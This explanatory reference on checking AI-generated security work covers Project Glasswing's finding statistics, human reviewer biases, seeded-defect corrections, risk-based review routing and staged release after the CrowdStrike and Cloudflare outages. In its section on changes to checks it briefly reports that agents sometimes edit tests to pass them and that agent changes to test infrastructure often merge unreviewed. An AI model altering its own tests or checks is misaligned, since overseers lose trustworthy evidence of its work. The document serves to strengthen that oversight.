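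The evidence on severity is much less consistent. The November dashboard compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. Of those that Claude rated high or critical, the firms rated 96% the same way. In May, the firms had confirmed only 69% of the real findings that Claude rated high or critical as belonging in that range. Much of the difference may come from selection, because the November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes severe ones.

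The same comparison suggests that the lower-rated findings are worth sampling. Of the 438 findings in it that Claude rated medium or low, the firms rated 38 (8.7%) high or critical. At that rate, the 16,817 lower-rated findings from May would include well over 1,000 severe vulnerabilities, but these 438 were not a random sample either.

Maintainers, who know how people use their software, gave lower severity ratings than Claude. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

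### What Anthropic counts as a real vulnerability

The 94.2% also depends on a generous definition. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the code is rarely reachable. Counting these makes sense for judging whether the model invents flaws, but less so for estimating the number of separate vulnerabilities, since one flaw reported three times would count as three.

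In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports to maintainers, mainly because many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts about 1,654 duplicates and another 419 withdrawn findings. It gives the duplicates as 4.4% of all 37,966 findings, but Anthropic marks duplicates in its public ledger, where they make up about 23% of the 7,349 entries. If the same share applied to the 3,900 vulnerabilities projected in May, about 3,000 of them would be distinct.

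VulnCheck questions how the share of real findings could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. Under Anthropic's definition, duplicates could increase without lowering the share, but the withdrawals are harder to judge because Anthropic withdraws findings for several reasons.

### Reports that nobody outside had checked

By May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports, 1,129 of them (71%) without outside review. Anthropic sent those 1,129 at the maintainers' request, and the model had rated 175 of them high or critical. By November, maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without outside review. Anthropic warns that these 3,225 may include false positives.

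The 94.2% comes from findings that the firms reviewed, so it may not hold for the unreviewed reports. If it did, about 190 of the 3,225 would be false. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had decided 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. If other maintainers rejected the unreviewed reports at the same rate, they would reject about 1,800. That is probably too high, because curl is a single project that many people have already searched for flaws, and some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs. Still, the gap between 190 and 1,800 shows how little anyone can infer about the unreviewed reports from the reviewed ones. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred would narrow that range considerably.

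Anthropic considers the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of the project's impact than the share of findings judged real. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the reported vulnerabilities, or 12%. VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger, perhaps partly because Anthropic withholds details until each disclosure period ends. A missing patch is weak evidence that a report was wrong, because maintainers are short of time and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

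The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to the May update because outsiders could not check it, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. For each finding in the ledger, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details, so that people can later check that nobody has altered those details.

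These hashes do not show how Anthropic chose the findings for review. But Anthropic could publish hashes of all its findings before review and use a public source of random numbers to pick the sample. Outsiders could then confirm that the sample was random without seeing any unpatched flaws.

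## How human reviewers err when the machine is usually right

Reading a sample gives a good estimate of the defect rate only if the experts judge the sampled artifacts correctly. People who check a machine that rarely fails tend to defer to it, lose attention over long sessions, and overlook things that seldom appear. Psychologists have studied these three causes of error for decades.

### Deference, fatigue and rarity

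Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured it in 80 students using a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

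The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid recommended the wrong response on six other events, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for students without it. A good aid can therefore reduce total errors even though its users miss many of the errors it makes.

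Fading attention is a separate problem that occurs even without a machine to rely on. Psychologists call the resulting decline in performance the vigilance decrement. In 1948, after a request from the Royal Air Force, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

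The third effect, the low-prevalence effect, is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the founding experiment, when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experts are also susceptible. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that mammographers missed 30% of cancers when cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when it was common.

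People are also more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. Players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Some of these misses are easy to prevent. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed few rare targets when they could correct an answer they had given too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention, so the effects of rarity and fatigue probably overlap.

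### Why better generators make defects harder to spot

Better generators and stronger gates both make defects rarer in what reviewers read. Suppose a model gets 5% of 1,000 artifacts wrong, and the gates catch 80% of the defective ones without rejecting any sound ones. Reviewers then receive 960 artifacts, 10 of them defective. An expert who reads 20 a day will come across a defect about once a week. If a better model gets 1% wrong and better gates catch 90% of those, reviewers receive 991 artifacts, one of them defective. The same expert will then come across a defect about once every ten weeks.

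Any remaining defect is also likely to be hard to find, since it has already passed the parsers, tests and AI reviewers. Reviewers may also become less careful as the machine's record improves. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid often gave bad advice made fewer errors than those who trusted it more.

Improving the generator is still worthwhile, although the low-prevalence effect reduces the benefit. At the miss rates in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, reviewers would miss 35 defects in a batch of 1,000 items if 500 were defective, but only three if 10 were. If the miss rate stayed at 7%, they would miss fewer than one of those 10. Making defects 50 times rarer therefore makes missed defects only about 12 times rarer.

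None of these experiments used code or detection rules. Most involved searching pictures for a few seconds at a time, whereas a careful review takes many minutes and requires reasoning. The effects probably occur in code review too, but their size could be quite different.

### AI reviews that direct attention

A controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on code. Yang and colleagues cite it as a caution against trusting AI reviewers too much. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and had 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews without help and another third starting from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had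 written this review themselves but presented it as automatic.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With ChatGPT's help, developers reported about four more issues per review but found no more of the faults planted in the code. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, and ChatGPT's additional findings averaged 1.6. In one of those findings, ChatGPT suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear. It also missed a serious planted bug in which a program meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8.

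ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers who used them added only about eight percentage points. Without help, developers found half of all the planted faults. If those with the reviews had also found half of the faults ChatGPT missed, the total would have been about 71%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians and the faults ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find. But Tufano and colleagues found that developers concentrated on the lines the AI review mentioned, which would explain why they found so little elsewhere.

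AI reviews did not save time either. Even developers with the complete review took as long as those without help, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

The programs were short, and most of the planted faults made code harder to maintain rather than insecure. Current models are also much better reviewers than GPT-4 was. If developers today relied on Claude Opus 5, which found 71.9% of known bugs on CRBugBench, they would start from a more complete list. To add to it, they would have to find bugs among the remaining 28%, where the AI review gives them no reason to look.

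*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code than those who did not, but were more confident that it was secure. Later evidence is mixed. The same paper cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in over 90% of 200 applications written mostly by AI, but that figure includes no comparison with applications written by people. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers were no more confident with an AI review than without one. The confidence findings may differ because working code reassures developers more than a list of problems does.

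### When people distrust the machine

People can also trust a model too little. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 Master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. One was a path-checking flaw much like the one in plexus-utils. Participants saw two patches for each vulnerability, chose the one they thought was better and explained why.

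GPT-4o had written one patch in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. All the patches passed the relevant tests and the researchers' inspection. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the patches, which was the chosen patch in half the rounds and the rejected patch in the other half. They said a language model had written the other patch. Participants could then change their choice.

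Iannone and colleagues analysed 372 choices by 93 people, leaving out those who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks:

| Stated author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| Language model | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |

Overall, participants abandoned 17.2% of the patches attributed to a model and 6.5% of those attributed to a person. Some people therefore switch when given a second chance even if the patch is attributed to a person, and the model label accounts for the other 11 percentage points. The label made no difference among professionals, but 28 choices under each label are too few to rule out an effect as large as the students'. In more than 70% of their final explanations, participants did not comment on who had written the patch.

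Switching did no harm here because every patch worked. The experiment therefore measures prejudice against a label and cannot show whether wary reviewers catch more bad patches. Wariness would help if it made people read more closely, but some people just chose the patch labeled as human-written.

The professionals may have been too trusting in another way. They mentioned security in 27% of their initial explanations, compared with 49% for students, and paid more attention to coding practices. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were correct because they knew they had passed tests. If so, they relied on the tests even though passing them is weak evidence that a patch is secure.

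People's estimates of a machine's reliability can also differ from how much they rely on it. Students in Skitka's experiment estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students who worked without the aid.

The two experiments differed in ways that may explain the opposite results. Participants in the patch experiment considered one decision at a time, with the label in front of them and an alternative they could choose without extra effort or penalty. Skitka's students had to divert attention from another task to check the aid, and when it missed an event, nothing prompted them to look. Bulk review is more like Skitka's experiment. OpenAI warns that some developers are treating a clean AI review as a guarantee, which is the same mistake Skitka's students made.

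### Testing the countermeasures

One way to keep an AI review from directing a reviewer's attention is to show it only after they have submitted their own. Tufano and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Their results support it indirectly, since developers working without an AI review commented on a wider range of lines. Research on older forms of code inspection is also encouraging. A study by Votta found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, before they met to discuss the code (cited in Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*).

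Developers may not like working in this order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared AI reviews shown at the start with AI help on request. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference is not evidence that they found more faults that way.

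A team might also require reviewers to give a reason for each approval. Iannone and colleagues asked for a written explanation of every choice, and the label still influenced people. About 10% of the initial explanations were vague, and 14 of the 372 contained no valid reason. Since everyone had to write explanations, the experiment can't show whether the requirement reduced the bias.

In Skitka's second experiment, which involved 144 students, adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation had no measurable effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify every one. Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of times students followed bad advice from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. But it did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid failed to announce them, which is the situation a reviewer faces when an AI tool has reported no problems.

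Changing the question reviewers answer may help more than asking them to be careful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of reporting whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned when other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target.

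A security team could have reviewers name the line most likely to be wrong in every artifact, then check that line with a test or solver. For a firewall change, the reviewer might pick the rule with the widest address range, and a solver could determine whether it exposes a database. This avoids the second human judgement that brought the effect back, but it has not been tested on security work.

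Limiting reviewers' workload helps them stay attentive. Mackworth found that shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all improved detection. Limiting the material reviewers must consider for each judgement may also help, since the intrusion experts approved more rules on the largest network without becoming more willing to deploy them. But extra time does not solve the problem that people miss targets more often when they are rare. Becker and colleagues report that this low-prevalence effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which areas they had not yet searched. If Fleck and Mitroff are right about hasty answers, a short delay before release, during which reviewers can withdraw an approval, would be a low-effort safeguard.

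Adding a second person has produced mixed results. Pairs in Skitka's experiment made as many errors as students working alone, although the second student also had arithmetic to do. Some studies of searches for rare targets found that a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect, and others found no reduction.

### Seeded defects as a countermeasure

A seeded defect is a known fault planted among real items. Many countries require airports to use a version of this in security screening. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training.

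Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched arrays of 24 shapes for a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 10% of the real searches. The researchers added 50 searches that always contained a target to one block of 150 real searches, and gave feedback after each added search. Students found 75.6% of the real targets in that block and 68.0% in a block without planted targets. Their false alarms did not increase significantly.

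The benefit was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. In an earlier experiment with the same two letters, students who saw planted targets of only one letter found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted searches, but did not inspect more shapes, which may explain the result. Planting open firewall ports in a batch could therefore help reviewers spot open ports but not a detection rule that omits `-enc`.

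Other studies are less favourable to seeding. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven countermeasures Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding known cases did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved. Seeding probably helps attention only modestly, so its main value is in measuring how much reviewers miss.

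### Correcting a sampled defect rate

To correct a defect rate for reviewers' mistakes, a team needs two measurements. Sensitivity, s, is the share of defective artifacts that reviewers flag, which is their recall. Specificity, c, is the share of sound artifacts that they pass. If the true defect rate is p, the share of artifacts that reviewers flag, q, combines correct catches with false alarms:

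q = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose experts read a random sample of 300 artifacts from a batch of 10,000 and flag 12, or 4%. Without telling them which ones, the team has mixed in 50 seeded defects and 200 artifacts that it knows are sound. The experts catch 35 of the seeded defects, so s is 0.70, and wrongly flag two of the sound artifacts, so c is 0.99:

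```
p = (0.04 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1)
  = 0.03 / 0.69
  = 4.3%
```

The corrected estimate is about 430 defective artifacts in the batch instead of 400. The correction is small because the experts' false alarms and missed defects nearly cancel out. Of the 12 artifacts they flagged in the sample, about nine are defective and three are sound, and they missed about four other defective ones.

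At 20 reviews a day, an expert needs ten days to read 200 sound artifacts. A second look at the 12 flagged artifacts takes much less time. If the second look clears three of them, q falls to 3%, and c becomes 1 because no false alarms remain. The formula then reduces to q / s, or 3% / 0.70, which again gives 4.3%. This works only if the second look is accurate.

The same correction applies when the experts find no defects. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the defect rate at 1%. If the experts catch only 70% of defects, the limit rises to 1% / 0.70, or about 1.4%.

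When defects are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the estimated defect rate. If c in the example were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the estimate would fall from 4.3% to 2.9%. If c were 0.99 but the experts flagged only 0.5% of the sample, the formula would return a negative defect rate. The team could not then distinguish real defects from false alarms, and would have to recheck everything flagged.

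Sensitivity is uncertain too. With 35 catches out of 50, the true figure could be from about 56% to 81%, which would put the defect rate between 3.8% and 5.5% even if the other two figures were exact. More seeds would narrow the range but take more of the experts' time.

The correction also assumes that seeded defects are as hard to find as real ones. If experts catch 70% of the seeds but only 40% of the real defects, the true rate in the example is 7.7%, not 4.3%. Any seed that a gate would reject is too easy, because the real defects in the sample have passed every gate. Past escaped defects make good seeds if the reviewers don't recognise them. But a team can seed only the kinds of fault it knows about, so the formula can't correct for kinds that the whole team overlooks.

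If planted faults make reviewers more alert, the reviewers' measured sensitivity applies only while seeding continues, so a team that stops seeding after a month should not keep using that month's figure. The pipeline must also automatically block every seeded artifact from release, because reviewers will approve some of them, as they did with 15 of the 50 here.

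## Deciding what a person reads and releasing the rest in stages

Expert reading is scarce and fallible, so a team should spend it where it is likely to prevent the most damage. One way to rank the artifacts that have passed the automatic gates is:

priority = P(defect) × harm × P(a person would catch it) / minutes to read

If harm is the number of hours needed to repair the damage, the result is the hours saved per minute of reading. The inputs below are invented:

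| Item | Chance of a defect | Harm (hours) | Chance a person catches it | Minutes | Hours saved | Hours saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression rule that silences alerts about `backup.exe` | 20% | 200 | 60% | 10 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Change to login code | 5% | 1,000 | 50% | 60 | 25 | 0.42 |
| Narrow alert rule for encoded PowerShell commands | 30% | 50 | 20% | 15 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Regenerated client library, 3,000 lines | 2% | 20 | 10% | 240 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

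Reading the login change saves slightly more time than reading the suppression rule, but it takes an hour, in which an expert could read six such suppression rules and save 144 hours. The alert rule is the most likely of the four to be defective, yet it comes third because readers seldom notice what a rule leaves out. A simulated attack that uses `-enc` would expose the gap in minutes. When people are unlikely to catch a defect, the team should look for another check instead of just moving the item down the list.

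The library comes last despite its length. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) warns against judging a change's risk by its size. A twelve-line change that adds an index to a table of fifty million rows can lock the table and take a service down, while thousands of regenerated lines may carry almost no risk.

A team can estimate the chance of a defect from earlier samples of similar artifacts, and raise that estimate for changes that AI reviewers handle badly, such as bug fixes and large mixed changes. Harm is harder to estimate, and it can decide which changes a person reads first. If the estimated harm from a flaw in the login code were 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, that change would move to the top. Rewind, the backup company where North works, avoids relying on such guesses for its most sensitive code by requiring a person to approve every change to authentication, secrets,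 encryption or the rules about who can approve future changes.

### Exceptions and changes to the checks

A bad alert rule may waste analysts' time but usually leaves the organisation no more exposed than before. A bad suppression rule removes working protection, possibly in dozens of detection rules at once, and may stay in force for years, like the exclusions in SigmaHQ's public rules. Most suppression rules take only a few minutes to read, so reviewers should read them early.

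An expiry date limits the damage from exclusions that reviewers get wrong. Rewind's AI code reviewer has a suppression list for findings that engineers consider noise. Each entry expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again, which North says prevents the list from gradually hiding a whole class of real problems. A security team could also set expiry dates for exclusions in its detection rules.

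Changes to the checks also belong near the top of the reading list, since agents sometimes edit tests in order to pass them. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that changed both a program and the setup for testing and deploying it. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of these pull requests merged without human inspection. Among outside contributors, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower when the contributor was an agent.

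### Companies that route changes by risk

Meta's RADAR, which Adams and colleagues describe, is the largest published system of this kind. Many of the AI-written changes it handles come from runbooks, which are stored prompts for one type of change, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and engineers have seldom reversed or rejected them. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can make in a day, and excludes runbooks with "test" in their names so that they can't alter test infrastructure unsupervised.

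A machine-learning model then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. Changes from trusted runbooks must rank in the safest half, and those from most other AI tools in the safest 20%. Finally, a language model reads the code. It approves a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a category Meta considers safe. Approved changes wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

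RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the reversal rate and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. These figures are good evidence that Meta can identify a large group of safe changes. They don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble whoever reviews them. Meta could compare the two by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers.

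Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety, but they give one combined incident rate instead of separate rates for before and after.

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web hosting company Vercel, describes a language model that labels every pull request in the company's largest code repository as high or low risk, at about 5 cents each. Vercel first ran the classifier for about three weeks without acting on its labels, then showed the labels to engineers, and finally let low-risk changes merge without human approval. Before starting, it set limits that would end the experiment, for example if the reversal rate rose above three times the usual 1.7%.

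During the experiment, engineers reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Large high-risk changes waited 9.0 hours for a first review instead of 24.7, and security concerns came up in 27.2% of reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. These results suggest that reviewers made good use of the time they saved.

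The classifier labelled 92% of security changes high risk and the rest low risk, although a separate rule still sends protected files to a person. It also labels a change low risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines, which is a weakness for security work because the danger often depends on a policy or setting elsewhere. Engineers reverse only the faulty changes they notice. The single change that caused an incident had been labelled high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

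Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* makes a weaker argument from similar experience. Intercom, which sells customer service software, lets AI approve 19% of its code changes, and points out that people had approved every change that caused a past outage. But if people approved nearly all changes in those years, they would also have approved nearly all the changes that caused outages, even if human review worked well.

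Amazon has tried predicting risk from the code change alone. Its model for Prime Video, described in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.846 on past changes. Language models given a few examples did much worse. The researchers planned to compare the model's predictions with live results before letting it affect releases.

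### Reading a random share of the low-risk group

A risk model will always rate some defective changes as safe. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an earlier risk model at Meta. Flagging the riskiest half of changes would have caught 84.6% of severe incidents, so the other 15.4% came from the half the model rated safer.

The team should reserve part of each day's reading for a random sample of the low-risk group. Otherwise, a risk model retrained on the experts' findings will keep ranking the same kinds of artifacts highest. Suppose five experts together read 100 artifacts a day, 80 from the top of the ranking and 20 at random from the rest. After four working weeks, they will have read 400 random artifacts. If none of the 400 has a defect, the 95% upper confidence limit on the low-risk group's defect rate is about 0.75%.

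Voluntary reviews can't replace this sample. Vercel's engineers chose to review 43% of low-risk changes, but presumably picked the ones that interested or worried them. Kamalı and colleagues suggest adding a separate stage in which someone reviews the routing decisions. This takes less time than reading the artifacts, since the reviewer only has to decide whether a change to, say, a login database should count as low-risk.

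### From alert-only mode to every machine

Staged release limits the harm from whatever the experts didn't read. A new rule that blocks suspicious logins might go through these steps:

1. **Alert-only mode.** The rule runs on live logins and records which ones it would have blocked, without blocking any. An analyst checks whether they include ordinary employees.
2. **A small share of machines.** The rule starts blocking on 1% of machines, which engineers call canaries. The company's own test machines usually go first.
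3. **Automatic rollback.** A monitoring program compares the canaries with the other machines. If crashes, failed logins or alert volumes exceed limits set in advance, it restores the previous version without waiting for a person.
4. **Wider deployment.** The rule goes to 10% of machines, then half, then all of them. Monitoring continues throughout, with a waiting period after each increase.

A fault that crashes every machine will appear on the first canary. If a fault affects only one machine in 1,000, such as those with an old driver, the chance of seeing it is about 10% with 100 canaries and 95% with 3,000. The canaries also have to resemble the other machines. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, says it releases changes to one of its systems to free customers first. That protects paying customers, but a fault in a feature that only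 they use would not appear until the change reached them.

Staging also takes time, and in the meantime attackers can still reach the machines waiting for the new rule. If an attack is already under way, each stage may have to last minutes instead of days.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024). No AI wrote the update, but its content was much like the rules discussed in this reference. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this kind of content as matching criteria developed by detection engineers.

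CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of attack. In February 2024 the company added a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm as long as the twenty-first field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the software then didn't need to look for a value. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there, so they passed. A separate stress test also passed, as did the first four updates CrowdStrike released to customers.

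One of the two rules in the July update specified a real value for that field. CrowdStrike's validator, which checks content before release, approved the rule because the validator was also built on the assumption that the software would receive 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the software tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. It did not check for the end of the list, so it read invalid memory and crashed Windows.

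CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, starting with its own machines and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent detection content to every online machine with a recent version at once. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike says it relied on the March stress test, the validator and the success of earlier updates. None of these covered the case that failed, a non-wildcard value in one field. More tests with a wildcard in that field would have increased the company's confidence without making the update safer.

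CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the number of Windows machines online with its software did not return to about 99% of normal until 29 July. Withdrawing an update doesn't help a machine that crashes before it can receive the correction. The company has since added a feature that detects repeated crashes and puts the machine into a safe mode, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025).

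A canary release would almost certainly have contained this failure, because the software crashed the next time Windows reported activity on one of those channels. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 0.1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 8,500 would have crashed. The company now releases detection content in stages. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires members of its antivirus partner programme to do the same.

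### Cloudflare's oversized file

Sixteen months later, Cloudflare made a similar mistake with a file that no person or AI had written. The file lists features, which are traits that help Cloudflare's bot detection system tell automated visitors from people. A database query generates the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare used to send it straight to its whole network so that the system could keep up with attackers.

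In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) attributes the outage to an engineer's change to database permissions, which caused a database query to return duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed a list of features, which normally had about 60 entries, past its limit of 200. Software that routes customers' traffic could not load the longer list and failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours.

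Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, but it sent each new file to the whole network at once. Some parts of the database produced good files and others produced bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Staging the permissions change therefore made the fault harder to diagnose, because Cloudflare had not also staged the release of the files.

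Customers still using an older version of the routing software saw no errors from the same file, but the system gave all their visitors a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many real people, which tends to draw complaints. If the default score had marked everyone as human, bots would have got through and few customers would have noticed.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, before it had finished extending staged release to its configuration data. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers used an emergency switch to turn off an internal testing tool, and the change reached the entire network within seconds. They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and it triggered an old bug that affected 28% of the company's web traffic for about 25 minutes. A rollback mechanism also needs to be tested on every kind of artifact it might have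 to withdraw.

By spring 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. If a program can't read a new configuration file, it now keeps using the old one. If there is no old file, some programs let traffic through without the check. This is much better for customers than an outage, but the failure is harder to notice. Without an alarm for out-of-date files and disabled checks, the protection could remain weakened for weeks.

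### Failures that staging does not reveal

Both companies learned of their failures within minutes because machines crashed or websites stopped working. A canary release detects faults like these because the monitoring program can measure their effects. But a rule that misses attacks causes no crashes and few false alarms on the canaries, so it doesn't trigger an automatic rollback.

In September 2024, a fix for Microsoft's log collection service triggered a bug in the software that uploads logs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that logs began to go missing on 2 September and that Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September, but took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround. The affected services included Entra, which handles logins, and Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. Customers' systems kept running, but rules that depended on the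 missing records could not fire.

Microsoft later fixed the problem by rolling back a service change, Cybersecurity Dive reports. This restored log collection but could not recover the lost records, which covered more than two weeks. If someone broke into a customer's systems in that period, the evidence may no longer exist.

A team has to keep testing the live system after release to find silent failures. Every week, it can choose machines at random, rerun the harmless simulated attacks it used before release, and confirm that each attack produces an alert within a few minutes. A missing alert could mean that logs have stopped arriving, an update has renamed a field, or someone has added an exclusion that is too broad. If logging has failed on 5% of machines, a test on 60 random machines has a 95% chance of including at least one where it has failed.

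Real incidents can reveal attacks that nobody thought to simulate, but only if someone discovers the incidents. After each one, the team should work out which rule ought to have fired, why it didn't, and which checks approved that rule. Rewind's system automates part of this. When an incident report refers to a code change, the system shows whether AI approved the change and shows the AI's review. The team can then turn the missed attack into a permanent test and search for other rules with the same gap.

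### One batch through every layer

Amazon Web Services combines several of these layers in a system that writes detection rules for newly published vulnerabilities. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe five checks:

1. The rule must classify at least eight of ten test requests correctly. A language model writes these requests, seven malicious and three harmless.
2. An AI judge estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or to match something harmless.
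3. The rule runs on a sample of real web traffic, where it must match between 10 and 500 addresses.
4. More than 70% of those addresses must have a record of malicious activity.
5. A security engineer reviews the rule.

In a comparison on 50 vulnerabilities, adding the judge and its feedback cut the number of rules with false positives by 67% without reducing the number of good rules. But the generator and the judge are both Claude models, which Garg and colleagues acknowledge could bias the judge. The two may also miss the same errors. The address records come from outside the model, but they measure only precision. A rule can also miss two of the seven malicious test requests and still pass.

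A worked example shows how much shared blind spots can matter. Suppose a model writes 10,000 artifacts in two working weeks. All of the following inputs are assumptions:

- 500 artifacts (5%) are defective. If released, 40% of the defects would be loud and 60% silent.
- If each layer checked all 500, the parser would catch 10%, tests and simulated attacks 60%, and the AI reviewer 70%, which is close to the best result on known bugs in public code.
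- Experts read 1,000 artifacts, which contain half of the remaining defects, and catch 60% of those. They therefore catch 30% overall.
- Staged release catches 90% of loud defects and no silent ones.
- The model correctly repairs everything that the checks reject, and false alarms take no time.

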